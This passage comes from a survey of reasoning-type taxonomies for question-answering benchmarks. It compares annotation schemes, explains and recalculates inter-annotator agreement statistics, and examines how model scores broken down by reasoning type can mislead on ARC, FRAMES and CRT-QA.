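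Schlegel and colleagues applied their scheme to 50 questions from each of six datasets. The four query-like types appeared in 80% of the sample from HotpotQA, which was designed for multi-step questions, and the arithmetic types in 68% of the sample from DROP, which was designed for calculation. In the datasets not designed for such reasoning, these types together appeared in only 6% to 8% of questions. NewsQA was one of these, yet Trischler and colleagues counted 20.7% of its questions as synthesis. The small samples may explain some of the gap, but the definitions probably explain part of it too. Synthesis covers any answer that draws on several sentences, even if only a pronoun links them, while Schlegel and colleagues record pronouns as a feature of the language, not as reasoning.

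### Separate axes instead of a list

Rogers and colleagues found that these lists mix items from different levels of analysis. Coreference, for example, is a feature of language, while deduction is a way of drawing a conclusion, and one question can involve both. They instead described every question on five dimensions.

Inference is how the reader gets from the evidence to the answer, and how strongly the evidence supports it. In deduction the conclusion must be true if the evidence is, while in induction it is only likely. Retrieval is knowing whether an answer exists and where to look for it. Interpreting the input means understanding words and numbers and the operations that language and mathematics define on them, such as adding or picking out a subset. World modelling means keeping track of the situation in the text, including where things are, when events happened, what caused them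 and who knows about them. The fifth dimension is whether the answer takes a chain of such steps.

Comparison is the clearest example of why they separate the dimensions. Suppose John wears white and Mary wears black, and the question is who wears darker clothes. The reader has to understand the word "darker", which is a matter of language, and then deduce the answer from two facts. Other comparisons might require only the language, because the text already states the result. An annotator who can only write "comparison" can't record this difference.

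Questions about time are similar. A question about the order of two events calls for deduction if the story determines the order, and for induction if the reader has to rely on how such events usually go, for example that people in restaurants eat before they pay. Both would probably be tagged "temporal" on a flat list.

The dimensions also make the precedence rule in the ARC scheme unnecessary, because annotators record both multi-step reasoning and comparison. The dimensions separate the four query-like types of Schlegel and colleagues, with bridge under multi-step reasoning and constraint under operations on sets, which is part of interpreting the input.

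The dimensions are less independent than the description suggests. Every question requires some interpretation of its words, so marking that dimension yes or no would be uninformative, and annotators would have to use its finer subtypes. Multi-step reasoning is by definition a chain of steps from the other four dimensions. The scheme is also demanding to apply, and Rogers and colleagues concede that identifying the types of inference takes the most specialist knowledge. They used the scheme to organize a survey of datasets but did not label a sample of questions with it, so it is unclear whether annotators could apply it consistently.

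### One question under seven schemes

Suppose one sentence in a passage gives the length of the Volga as 3,530 km, a later sentence gives the length of the Danube as 2,850 km, and the question is "Which river is longer, the Volga or the Danube?" The table shows how the question would probably be classified under each scheme, and what would change if the passage stated directly that the Volga is longer. None of the researchers tagged this example, so the entries are inferred from their written rules and examples. The entries for the schemes by Jansen and colleagues and Sugawara and colleagues are the least certain, because neither scheme has a type for comparison.

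| Scheme | Passage gives the two lengths | Passage says the Volga is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Properties | Properties |
| Clark and colleagues | Comparison | Comparison or linguistic matching |
| Boratko and colleagues | Comparison, then multi-step | Comparison, then linguistic matching |
| Trischler and colleagues | Synthesis | Word matching |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Mathematical reasoning | No skill required |
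| Schlegel and colleagues | Comparison, ordering of numbers, or both | Retrieval |
| Rogers and colleagues | Deduction; answer is in the passage; numbers and the word "longer"; physical properties; two facts | No deduction needed; answer is in the passage; the word "longer"; physical properties; one fact |

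## Whether annotators assign the same types

The Volga question can get a different tag under each scheme. Two people who apply the same scheme may also disagree about it, and a breakdown by reasoning type could look quite different depending on whose tags it uses. To check for this, researchers have two or more annotators tag the same questions independently and report how often they agree. Language testers worried about such disagreement decades ago, before there were AI benchmarks. Matthews's *Skill taxonomies and problems for the testing of reading* dates from 1990.

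If careful annotators with the same instructions often disagree, then either the definitions don't settle which tag applies or some questions have no single right tag. Agreement doesn't prove that a tag is right, since annotators may share the same mistaken idea.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of questions on which two annotators agree can mislead, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's κ, the usual correction for two annotators, is

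κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

where P is the share of questions on which they agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each type. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two annotators each tag the same 20 questions as retrieval or comparison. The first chooses retrieval 12 times and the second 10 times, and they agree on 16 questions, so P is 0.8. By chance they would both choose retrieval 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the time and both choose comparison 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the time, so E is 0.5. That gives κ = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

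If each annotator instead chooses retrieval for 18 of the 20 questions, and they again agree on 16, the raw agreement is still 80%, but E rises to 0.82 and κ falls to −0.11. The lower κ is fair, because all 16 agreements are on retrieval, and the annotators disagree about every question that either of them tagged as comparison. κ also depends on how common each type is in the sample, so the same two annotators could get a high κ on one test and a low one on another.

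Fleiss' κ extends the idea to three or more annotators by comparing them in pairs. Three annotators make three pairs per question. All three pairs agree if everyone chooses the same type, one pair agrees if only two people do, and none agrees if all three choose differently. P is the share of all pairs that agree. E is the sum of the squares of each type's share of all the tags.

For example, three annotators tag four questions as retrieval or comparison. They all choose retrieval for the first question and comparison for the second. They split two to one for retrieval on the third and two to one for comparison on the fourth. Eight of the twelve pairs of tags agree, so P is 0.67. Each type has half of the tags, so E is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and κ is 0.33.

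There is no natural threshold for a good κ. Boratko and colleagues write that anything above 0.2 typically counts as good agreement, which is lenient. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.21 to 0.40 indicate only fair agreement.

### When a question carries several tags

Both versions of κ assume that each annotator gives each question exactly one tag. If one annotator tags the tallest-person question as retrieval and comparison, and another only as comparison, neither version can count this as partial agreement. Researchers can keep only each annotator's first tag, or calculate a separate κ for each type, treating it as a yes-or-no choice.

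Another option is the F1 score, which is twice the number of tags that both annotators gave, divided by the sum of their tag counts. For the tallest-person question, the annotators' tag counts sum to three and they have one tag in common, so F1 is 2 × 1 / 3 = 0.67. F1 gives partial credit and works for any number of tags, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement. If most questions in a dataset are retrieval questions, two annotators can get a high F1 by writing "retrieval" nearly every time.

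Krippendorff's α gives partial credit and corrects for chance. It is 1 − D/C, where D is the average distance between the tags that different annotators gave the same question, and C is the average distance between sets of tags drawn at random from the whole collection. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. A simple choice for sets is the share of all the tags used by two annotators that only one of them used. The two annotators of the tallest-person question used two tags between them and shared one, so their distance is 0.5. Identical sets have distance 0, and sets with nothing in common have distance 1. α can also be calculated when questions have different numbers of annotators.

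The studies below report κ for the first tag, F1, or the share of questions on which all annotators agreed, so their main figures are hard to compare directly. None of them reports α.

### The science questions

Boratko and colleagues ran the most informative of these studies, because they tested both knowledge types and reasoning types with the same people and the same questions. Ten annotators from two institutions saw the questions in random order and could skip any of them, which may have raised agreement if they skipped the confusing ones. At least three annotators tagged each of 192 questions, and the researchers calculated Fleiss' κ from the tag that each annotator ranked first.

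All the annotators of a question agreed on its knowledge types for 64 of the 192 questions, and κ was 0.342. They agreed on reasoning types for only 27 questions, and the published κ is −0.683. Boratko and colleagues concluded that annotators did not agree on reasoning types above chance. *An Interface for Annotating Science Questions* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) reports the same κ for reasoning types.

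The reported κ of −0.683 can't be right, because Fleiss' κ can't fall below −1/(n − 1) with n annotators per question. That minimum is −0.5 for three annotators and −0.33 for four. For any type, the number of annotators choosing it varies across questions, and the average of the squared numbers is at least the square of their average. Summing over the types gives P ≥ (nE − 1)/(n − 1), where P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Substituting this into κ = (P − E)/(1 − E) gives κ ≥ −1/(n − 1). Three annotators reach the minimum if, for example, there are only three types and the annotators all choose different ones on every question. Each type then has a third of the tags, so E is 1/3, P is 0, and κ is −0.5.

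The two papers also contain enough information to work out the correct figure. For each type, their tables list the number of questions where it "appears", the number where it has a "majority" and the number where it has a "consensus". These terms most naturally mean that at least one, at least two or all three annotators put the type first. If so, the three counts add up to the number of times annotators chose the type. The results below were recalculated on this basis and appear in neither paper.

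The knowledge types are a good check on the method. Their counts add up to 576, exactly three tags for each of the 192 questions. Of the 576 pairs of tags on the same question, 286 match, so the observed agreement P is 0.497. The agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.235, which gives a κ of 0.342, the published value.

For the reasoning types, 192 of the 576 pairs agree, so P is 0.333. E is 0.151, which gives a κ of about +0.21. The result is approximate because the counts add up to 579 instead of 576, so at least one table entry must be slightly off, but an error of that size would change κ by only about 0.01. With these frequencies, κ would have been −0.18 even if no two annotators had ever agreed, so an error in one or two entries can't explain the published figure.

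Annotators therefore agreed about reasoning types only slightly more often than chance would predict. By the lenient standard that Boratko and colleagues used, +0.21 would barely count as good. Their broader finding still holds, since agreement was clearly lower for reasoning than for knowledge. The raw annotations are public as *ARCADE198* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018), so anyone can check the figure.

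### Which reasoning types caused the trouble

The same counts show how agreement varied by type. The table's third column gives the chance that when one annotator put a type first, a second did too. The last column gives the type's share of all the tags, which is the chance expected if annotators chose at random.

| Reasoning type | Times an annotator put it first | Second annotator agreed | Expected by chance |
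|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic | 26 | 54% | 4% |
| Analogy | 6 | 50% | 1% |
| Linguistic matching | 105 | 45% | 18% |
| Hypothetical / counterfactual | 89 | 37% | 15% |
| Question logic | 113 | 33% | 20% |
| Comparison | 62 | 31% | 11% |
| Causal / explanation | 106 | 28% | 18% |
| Physical model | 21 | 14% | 4% |
| Multi-step | 51 | 12% | 9% |

Algebraic questions are near the top, as expected, because calculations are easy to recognize. But a second annotator put the algebraic tag first only about half the time.

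Annotators agreed least on multi-step reasoning, barely more than chance would produce. At least one annotator put it first for 45 questions, two did for six of these, and all three did for none. This is partly because the instructions ranked it behind other types, but they did the same with linguistic matching, where agreement was much higher. The more likely cause is that annotators imagined the solver finding different facts, as with the redwood question. Agreement was also low on causal explanation, the one-fact counterpart of multi-step reasoning.

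At least one annotator put question logic first for 78 questions, but all three did so for only two. This is surprising, because it sounds easy to check whether a question makes sense without its answer options. Physical model also had low agreement on both lists, with 20% for the knowledge type of that name.

Agreement was mostly better on the knowledge types. When one annotator chose "experiments", a second agreed 67% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. This type depends on the subject of the question, which anyone can see, and not on the solver's sources. Agreement on "basic facts" was 56%, but annotators used that type so often that chance alone would give 39%.

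### Do annotators disagree about the types or their order?

κ was calculated from only each annotator's first tag, so "comparison, question logic" and "question logic, comparison" count as complete disagreement. Boratko and colleagues suggested that this might explain much of the low agreement on reasoning.

For each question, they used the annotators' full rankings to find a consensus ranking, the one that takes the fewest flips to turn into the annotators' rankings. A flip swaps two types that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings being compared. The average distance from the consensus was 2.57 flips for knowledge types and 6.57 for reasoning types. They took this to mean that annotators' rankings of the reasoning types were quite far apart. Some of this gap comes from the length of the lists, since the nine reasoning types form 36 pairs that can be flipped and the seven knowledge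 types form only 21.

They then ignored order by counting each annotator's first two tags together. Linguistic matching and explanation were still common on their own, while question logic was often combined with hypothetical reasoning, explanation or comparison. This supports the idea that the order of tags causes some of the disagreement, at least for question logic. Question logic describes the form of a question, so it can easily accompany a type that describes the thinking. For a question about the odd one out, the choice between question logic and comparison may be a matter of taste.

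Neither analysis shows how much of the disagreement is about the order of the types. Calculating Krippendorff's α on the public annotations with a distance that ignores order would test this more directly. A value much higher than 0.21 would mean that the annotators assigned mostly the same types but ranked them differently.

The consensus ranking also treats disagreements as mistakes. The method, known as the Kemeny rule, gives the most likely true ranking if there is one true ranking and each annotator departs from it at random. That may be reasonable when an annotator has overlooked a calculation, but it is less so when two annotators picture students who find different facts. Both annotators can be right about their own student, and the consensus ranking might describe neither student. For 54 of the 192 questions, each of the three annotators put a different reasoning type first.

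### Agreement on reading passages

Schlegel and colleagues report higher agreement on reading tests, where the passage determines which facts the solver has. The first author tagged all 300 questions, and the second author tagged 60 of them again. Their agreement, measured by F1, was 0.82 overall and ranged from 0.73 on ReCoRd, a fill-in-the-gap test on news articles, to 0.88 on HotpotQA.

An F1 of 0.82 means that the two annotators shared about 70% of all the different tags that they gave. This is good for such a long list of tags, but it is limited evidence of agreement on reasoning, because the figure also covers the type of answer, whether the expected answer is correct, the background knowledge needed, and features of the language. The annotators may have agreed almost perfectly on some parts of the scheme and poorly on others. The figure is also not corrected for chance, and both annotators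 wrote the paper that introduced the scheme. People who had only the written guidelines might have agreed less.

Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, provide a better comparison with the science questions. They hired three annotators who had tutored students for English exams or written reading questions. The annotators saw statements about passages from English exams in China, which students have to judge as true or not true, along with the right answers.

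For each statement, annotators first marked the sentences in the passage needed to judge it. They then labeled the statement by how many sentences it required and how far its wording departs from the passage. In one example, the passage is about a girl called Mia who enters a baking competition. "Mia's specialty was a chocolate cake" matches the words of one sentence, while "Mia loved baking and won first place" matches words from two. "Mia's cake was better than the other contestants' cakes" needs an inference from the sentence about her winning. Five of the nine labels are for statements that depend on one sentence, three are for statements that depend on several, and one is for statements that the passage can't settle. The scheme resembles the scale that Trischler and colleagues used for news articles.

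Hwang and colleagues removed problem cases, such as statements where an annotator disputed the official answer, which left 898 statements. All three annotators gave the same label to 53.23% of these, and at least two agreed on 86.41%. These figures aren't corrected for chance, but Hwang and colleagues report how common each label was in the final dataset, which allows a rough estimate of κ. The table compares this estimate with the recalculated figures for the science questions. The label frequencies leave out the statements on which all three annotators differed.

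| | Science questions, knowledge types | Science questions, reasoning types | Statements about passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| All three annotators agree | 33% | 14% | 53% |
| Exactly two agree | 49% | 58% | 33% |
| All three differ | 18% | 28% | 14% |
| Agreeing pairs (P) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Expected by chance (E) | 0.23 | 0.15 | about 0.15 |
| κ | 0.34 | about 0.21 | about 0.58 |

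Two of these columns have the same number of labels and nearly the same chance agreement, yet κ is more than twice as high for the statements about passages. The difference is too large to come from error in the rough estimate.

The passages and the procedure probably each explain part of it. An annotator who has marked the evidence can compare two pieces of text to see whether the words match, instead of imagining what a student would do. Hwang and colleagues also settled one common dispute in advance. If a sentence contains a pronoun that clearly refers to someone mentioned often in the passage, the annotator treats the sentence as enough by itself. If the reader has to look back to find out who is meant, the statement needs several sentences. In a fable about the feelings on an island, for example, one sentence names Sadness and the next has her saying she needs to be alone, so the annotators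 decided that "Sadness wanted to stay alone" needs both.

Even then, nearly half of the statements did not get the same label from everyone. Hwang and colleagues attribute some of the disagreements to small oversights, such as a missed paraphrase. The annotators also rated their confidence in each label, and no one ever reported low confidence. An annotator's confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether someone else would choose the same label.

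### When nearly every question gets the same tag

In *Linguistic Appropriateness and Pedagogic Usefulness of Reading Comprehension Questions*, Horbach, Aldabe and colleagues (2020) had people judge 299 English questions, mostly computer-generated, about biology texts. In one questionnaire item, the judges chose what a reader needs to answer a question: information from one place in the text, information from several places, the text plus outside knowledge, general knowledge alone, or the reader's own feelings or judgements. These choices come close to separating retrieval questions from multi-step questions and from those that need background knowledge.

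Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each question. The experts came from a group of 14 colleagues with some background in language technology and teaching, and the crowdworkers from a group of 211 people paid to do small tasks online. Annotators skipped this item if they had already judged the question incomprehensible, unclear or unanswerable. When skips are counted as a separate label, experts agreed on 72% of the questions (κ = 0.50) and crowdworkers on 53% (κ = 0.23).

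Much of the experts' κ comes from agreeing on which questions were too poor to judge, so the result favors expertise less clearly than it seems to. Where both annotators answered the item, experts agreed 83% of the time with a κ of 0.19, and crowdworkers 69% of the time with a κ of 0.14. Leaving out the other questions raised raw agreement but lowered κ. The κ formula implies that experts would have agreed on about 79% of the remaining questions by chance, which is possible only if nearly all the tags were the same, as in the second of the two 20-question examples.

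Percentage agreement and κ ranked the two languages in opposite order for the questions that teachers and trainee teachers wrote in Basque and German. Experts agreed on the information needed for 76% of the Basque questions and 60% of the German ones, but κ was 0.06 for Basque and 0.33 for German. Judged by percentages alone, the Basque annotators would seem more reliable. The κ values suggest instead that the German questions were more varied and that the annotators could tell some of the kinds apart.

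The low κ is the more relevant result for a taxonomy, because a taxonomy is meant to tell questions apart. If 90% of a dataset is plain retrieval, annotators can agree on most of the labels and still hardly agree on which questions make up the other 10%.

### Recognizing a multi-step question

Some confusion is natural with nine types. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, gave people only two types, questions that need one fact and questions that need several. They wanted to know if users of a search-based AI system could tell it when to run a longer, more expensive search. They recruited 40 crowdworkers, excluded one whose answers made no sense, and used questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia that records the steps to each answer.

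In four earlier tasks, the participants had answered multi-step questions from a set of facts, broken such questions into simpler ones, answered the simpler ones, and combined the answers. They had also read an explanation with the example "Where was the 40th President of the United States born?", which takes one fact to identify Ronald Reagan and another to find his birthplace. They should therefore have known what a multi-step question looks like.

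The 39 participants classified 67.9% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On the hardest question 20 of them were right, and on the easiest 32 were. Given these figures, two participants would have agreed with each other on at most about 61% of the questions. Su and colleagues also report 77.8% accuracy on the three single-step questions and 65.3% on the four multi-step ones. Those two figures average to about 71% across the seven questions, not 67.9%, so at least one of the three must be wrong. All three are poor for a choice between two options.

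The participants could usually do the reasoning itself, answering 80.2% of the multi-step questions correctly. When given the answers to the parts, they combined them into a correct final answer 97.3% of the time. Their most common mistake when breaking up a question was to leave out the last step, especially when it was obvious. For example, when splitting up a comparison, they would ask for the two facts but forget to ask which was larger.

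This suggests a reason why multi-step tags are so unreliable. People take easy steps without noticing them, so they don't count them. Someone who knows that Reagan was the 40th president may think the question requires looking up only one fact. If this is right, the instruction to tag "what a competent student would need" relies on the mistaken assumption that people who can answer a question can also report what answering it took.

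The study is a limited measure of agreement because it has only seven classification questions, participants spent an average of 11 seconds on each, and it compares their choices with an answer key instead of with each other. The key reflects how the dataset's builders linked their facts, so a participant who reasonably treated a well-known link as too trivial to count scored as wrong.

### What raises agreement

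The studies with high agreement differ from those with low agreement in several ways. Only Horbach and colleagues changed just one of these, the annotators, while keeping the questions and instructions the same. Their experts did better than crowdworkers, though only slightly on items that both annotators had answered. The rest of the evidence comes from comparisons between studies, which can suggest causes but not separate them.

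The usual remedy for disagreement between annotators is to write definitions of the types. Nobody measured agreement when annotators used the single examples that Clark and colleagues gave, so it is unclear whether the definitions by Boratko and colleagues improved it. Those definitions weren't enough, because agreement was low (κ = 0.21). The rules that seem to work best direct annotators to something visible, such as the calculation in an algebraic question or the sentences that Hwang and colleagues had people mark.

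Training probably helps as well. Hwang and colleagues paid their annotators extra for it, and Schlegel and colleagues had the advantage of designing the scheme themselves. But the four practice tasks that Su and colleagues set didn't make their participants reliable, perhaps because they were learning to answer questions rather than classify them.

The evidence that using fewer types improves agreement is mixed. Hwang and colleagues measured how well each annotator's original labels matched the final ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The match was 83.0 for the five levels of rewording and 84.9 when they merged these into three, but this gain is small and the two scores cover somewhat different sets of statements. Agreement was poor on Su and colleagues' two categories. Merging types helps if annotators were confusing those types with each other, but not if they are unsure about the boundary that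 remains. The boundary between one step and several seems especially difficult.

Researchers can also raise agreement after annotation by dropping the disputed questions. Hwang and colleagues removed the 122 statements on which all three annotators differed and settled the partly disputed ones themselves, which left 776. This gives a cleaner dataset, but it makes the types look more distinct than people find them, because the remaining statements are easier to classify. Keeping only the science questions on which at least two annotators put the same reasoning type first would leave 138 of the 192, including six multi-step questions. Requiring all three to agree would leave 27, none of them multi-step.

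## Model scores broken down by reasoning type

A breakdown by reasoning type is reliable only if its tags are accurate, and annotators often disagree about them. Even with accurate tags, a breakdown can mislead because a type has too few questions or usually occurs together with a harder type that causes the errors. The system may also have failed because it never found the facts it needed to reason about. All of these problems occur in published breakdowns, both where people tagged existing questions and where designers wrote questions to fit a type.

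### Computing a score for each type

A system's score for a reasoning type is the share of questions with that tag that it answers correctly. On multiple-choice tests, a system may rate several options as equally good. Boratko and colleagues gave partial credit for such ties, so a system that tied two options, one of them right, earned half a point.

The result is an estimate from a sample of questions, and a small sample leaves a lot of room for luck. A 95% interval shows how much. A common formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

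(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96.

In the breakdown by Boratko and colleagues, a text search program answered three of the eight "algebraic" questions correctly. This 37.5% was its best score on any reasoning type, but the formula gives an interval of about 14% to 69%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, well within that interval. Luck is the most likely explanation, because a program that only searches text can't calculate. Another program got none of the eight right, and its interval of 0% to 32% also includes 25%.

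Confidence intervals shrink slowly as questions are added. Estimating a score near 50% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 400 questions. Few tests have the roughly 350 questions of each type needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system's true accuracy of 60% on one type and 70% on another.

### When two types occur together

Suppose a system answers 100 questions with these results:

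| What the question requires | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Comparison | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Comparison and arithmetic | 20 | 12 (60%) |

The system scores 60% on the arithmetic questions and 75% on the other 80. But every arithmetic question here also requires comparison, and the system scores 60% on comparison questions whether or not they involve arithmetic. Arithmetic therefore adds no difficulty beyond that of comparison, and the breakdown could mislead someone into training the system on arithmetic.

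Even this conclusion is uncertain with so few questions. Accuracy is 60% in both groups (12 out of 20 and 24 out of 40), but the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 26 points in either direction, so arithmetic could still make questions quite a bit harder. Because no question requires arithmetic alone, the test doesn't measure how well the system does plain sums. Statistical models can control for many reasoning types at once, but they also need questions that require one type without the other.

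### Science questions: scores near chance

Boratko and colleagues grouped their science questions by the top tag in the annotators' consensus ranking and ran six systems on them. The systems were the text search; word2vec, which picks the option whose words are used most like the question's words; SemanticILP, which looks for links between the grammar of the question and the grammar of stored text; and three neural networks. The scores are percentages.

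| Reasoning type | Questions | Text search | word2vec | SemanticILP | DecompAttn | DGEM | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question logic | 63 | 14 | 25 | 22 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
| Linguistic matching | 38 | 26 | 21 | 29 | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Hypothetical / counterfactual | 27 | 19 | 30 | 19 | 29 | 33 | 22 |
| Causal / explanation | 25 | 12 | 28 | 12 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Multi-step | 19 | 21 | 16 | 16 | 22 | 33 | 26 |
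| Comparison | 11 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 30 | 14 | 47 |
| Algebraic | 8 | 38 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Physical model | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 36 | 18 |
| Analogy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All questions | | 18 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 27 |

No system did reliably better than guessing overall. The text search did worse, as expected, because the Challenge Set leaves out questions that a similar program had answered correctly. BiDAF's 47% on comparison is the highest score on any type with more than one question, but its interval runs from about 22% to 73%. With 54 scores in the table, a few should stand out by chance.

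Boratko and colleagues pointed out that all six systems scored at or below chance on question logic, the largest group. This is the best-supported pattern in the table, but the same systems scored close to chance on everything else, and scores by reasoning type can't show where a system is weak if it is mostly guessing.

A breakdown by reasoning type also reveals little about a system that is nearly always right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 96.3% of the Challenge Set correctly. At that rate, a model would get about seven of the questions labeled by type wrong, too few to show a pattern across nine types.

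### Science questions: better facts or better inference?

Jansen and colleagues had more to analyze in 2016 because their systems scored well above chance on 212 elementary exam questions. They first tested a retrieval program that scores each answer option by how closely a short passage matches the words in the question and that option. It answered 39% of the questions correctly when it searched study guides and dictionaries, and 43% when it searched about 100 tables of facts compiled for such exams. Two inference programs that link rows from different tables reached 54% and 56% using the same tables.

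This comparison changes one thing at a time. Better facts raised the score by four points, and a better way of combining the same facts raised it by another 11 to 13. A breakdown by type can then show which kinds of reasoning account for the gains. The table assigns each question to one of the seven older categories.

| Type | Questions | Retrieval from the tables | Two inference programs |
|---|---|---|---|
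| Taxonomic | 4 | 75% | 100%, 100% |
| Definitions | 27 | 63% | 59%, 63% |
| Properties of objects | 19 | 32% | 53%, 53% |
| Examples of situations | 40 | 48% | 70%, 58% |
| Causality | 30 | 40% | 60%, 53% |
| Processes | 26 | 48% | 36%, 64% |
| Domain-specific models | 66 | 32% | 43%, 53% |

Inference didn't help with definitions, as you would expect if those questions only require looking something up. It did help with causality and examples, which Jansen and colleagues class as complex inference. These results mostly support their classification. However, questions about properties of objects, which they class as retrieval, gained 21 points, and the two inference programs were 28 points apart on processes despite almost identical overall scores. The gain on properties amounts to only four questions, and the gap on processes to about seven.

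They also broke the scores down by the 21 finer types they had tagged in the explanations. Many questions count under several types, which hides most of the differences between types. A "kind of" link appears in the explanations of 176 of the 212 questions, so the score for that type could hardly differ from the overall score. Scores for the rarer types can change sharply on a few questions. Only 12 questions involve the structure of a whole process, and when the retrieval program switched from study guides to tables, its score on them rose from 25% to 75%, or from three right answers to nine.

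In 2019, the Allen Institute for AI reported that its Aristo program scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam.

### Did the system fail to find the facts or to use them?

Boratko and colleagues tested this directly on 47 of their questions. They used DrQA, a neural network that marks a stretch of text as the answer, and counted the option that overlapped most with that text as its choice. DrQA got 7 questions right when it read sentences from an automatic search on the question and its options, and 27 when it read sentences that the annotators had marked as relevant.

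DrQA answered the same questions both times, so the 42-point gain comes from the sentences it was given. A breakdown of the first run would have listed 40 failures under headings such as "multi-step" and "comparison", though DrQA could answer many of those questions once it had the right text. The 20 it still got wrong may be failures of reasoning, or DrQA may have handled that kind of text badly.

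The test probably overstates the role of retrieval. Annotators could check which option was correct before choosing sentences, and someone who picks two facts that together lead to the answer has already done part of the reasoning. The automatic search also returned sentences about the wrong options, which could lead DrQA to a wrong answer. A person choosing relevant sentences would have left most of those out.

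FRAMES applies the same idea to current language models and to questions that span several documents. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, had people write 824 questions that each need between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. The writers tagged each question with one or more of five types:

- numerical: counting, comparing or calculating
- tabular: using figures from a table or information box
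- multiple constraints: finding the one thing that meets several conditions, such as an airport near the crossing of two given highways
- temporal: reasoning through a timeline
- post-processing: a last step after the facts are in, such as writing a year in Roman numerals

The table gives the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with different amounts of help.

| What the model had to work with | Right |
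|---|---|
| The question only | 40.8% |
| Two articles from a keyword search | 45.2% |
| Four articles from a keyword search | 47.4% |
| Five rounds of searches that it planned itself | 66% |
| All the articles that the question's writer used | 72.9% |

The model got 59.2% of the questions wrong on its own and 27.1% wrong when given all the articles it needed, so missing information explains a little over half of the failures. Keyword search barely helped because it found only 15% of the needed articles, even with four results.

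With all the articles supplied, the model was least accurate on numerical, tabular and post-processing questions, which made up about 80% of its remaining errors. The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions carry those tags, because if 80% of them did, the three types would be no harder than the others. Krishna and colleagues put numerical questions at about 20% of the set. *Infogent*, another 2024 study, examines how systems gather evidence rather than how well the final model calculates, so it left out the numerical questions and kept 531. That implies 293 numerical questions, or 36% of the set. The figures may differ because Krishna and colleagues counted shares of all tags instead of shares of questions. The accuracy for each type is better evidence than the 80%, and it also suggests that the model is weakest at calculation and tables.

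On numerical questions, the model did better with its own searches than with the complete set of articles, so supplying every article does not set the upper limit for every type. One possible reason is that the search prompt told it to think step by step. Some failures that look like faulty reasoning may therefore come from how the researchers worded the prompt.

Scores on FRAMES have since risen a lot. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) lists 87.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 86.0% for GPT-5, 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, ran the rival models itself where no public score existed, according to its *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. FRAMES has 824 questions, too few to rank the top three scores. Kimi could search the web and run code, so it could use code for much of the calculating that Gemini had to do without running any. The published figures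 are overall scores, so they don't show how much of the numerical weakness remains.

Models still fail at both retrieval and reasoning on harder material. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) tested how well a model from the Qwen3 family checks claims against large tables of economic statistics. The model was right 20.4% of the time with the best tables the search found, and 36% with the correct table. In *DR-Arena* (2026), research agents, which search the web and write reports, competed in pairs over 789 rounds. An automatic judge attributed 32.3% of the defeats to faulty logic and 30.0% to incomplete coverage. The near-even split partly reflects the tasks, which the designers wrote to test both.

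### Questions about tables

*CRT-QA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed of these human-tagged breakdowns. ChatGPT drafted questions about Wikipedia tables, and people picked the good ones and told it how to improve the rest. The final set has 744 answerable questions and 256 with no definite answer. For each answerable question, annotators wrote out the solution steps and chose a type for each one. Steps that a single database command could do, such as sorting, count as operations, and the others count as reasoning.

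The table compares two ways of using GPT-4. In one, it saw two worked examples and reasoned step by step in words. In the other, it wrote a program that computed the answer. Answers counted as correct only if they matched the expected ones exactly. The question counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reasoning type | Questions (about) | Step by step | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
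| Aggregating (counts, totals, averages) | 432 | 49% | 55% |
| Arithmetic | 218 | 55% | 62% |
| Quantifiers ("any", "all") | 180 | 77% | 75% |
| Grounding (matching "success" to a "wins" column) | 134 | 57% | 57% |
| Temporal | 29 | 52% | 41% |
| Spatial or geographical | 19 | 53% | 37% |
| Auto-categorization (grouping entries by kind) | 8 | 67% | 33% |
| Other common sense | 373 | 61% | 61% |
| All | 744 | 59% | 60% |

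Writing a program helped with aggregation and arithmetic questions, and these groups are large enough that the gains are fairly credible. It also seems to have hurt scores on temporal, spatial and categorization questions badly, but each of those drops amounts to about three questions. GPT-4's categorization score ranged from 11% to 75% across all the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried.

Models may score highest on quantifiers because the answers are easier to guess. The example question for quantifiers asks whether any shows aired throughout a season on all networks, which takes a yes or no answer. The example for aggregating asks how many matches ended without a goal, which takes a number. If these examples are typical, a guess has an even chance of being right on quantifier questions and almost none on aggregating questions. Questions also require nearly two reasoning types on average,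 so the low score on aggregating could come partly from the other types those questions require.

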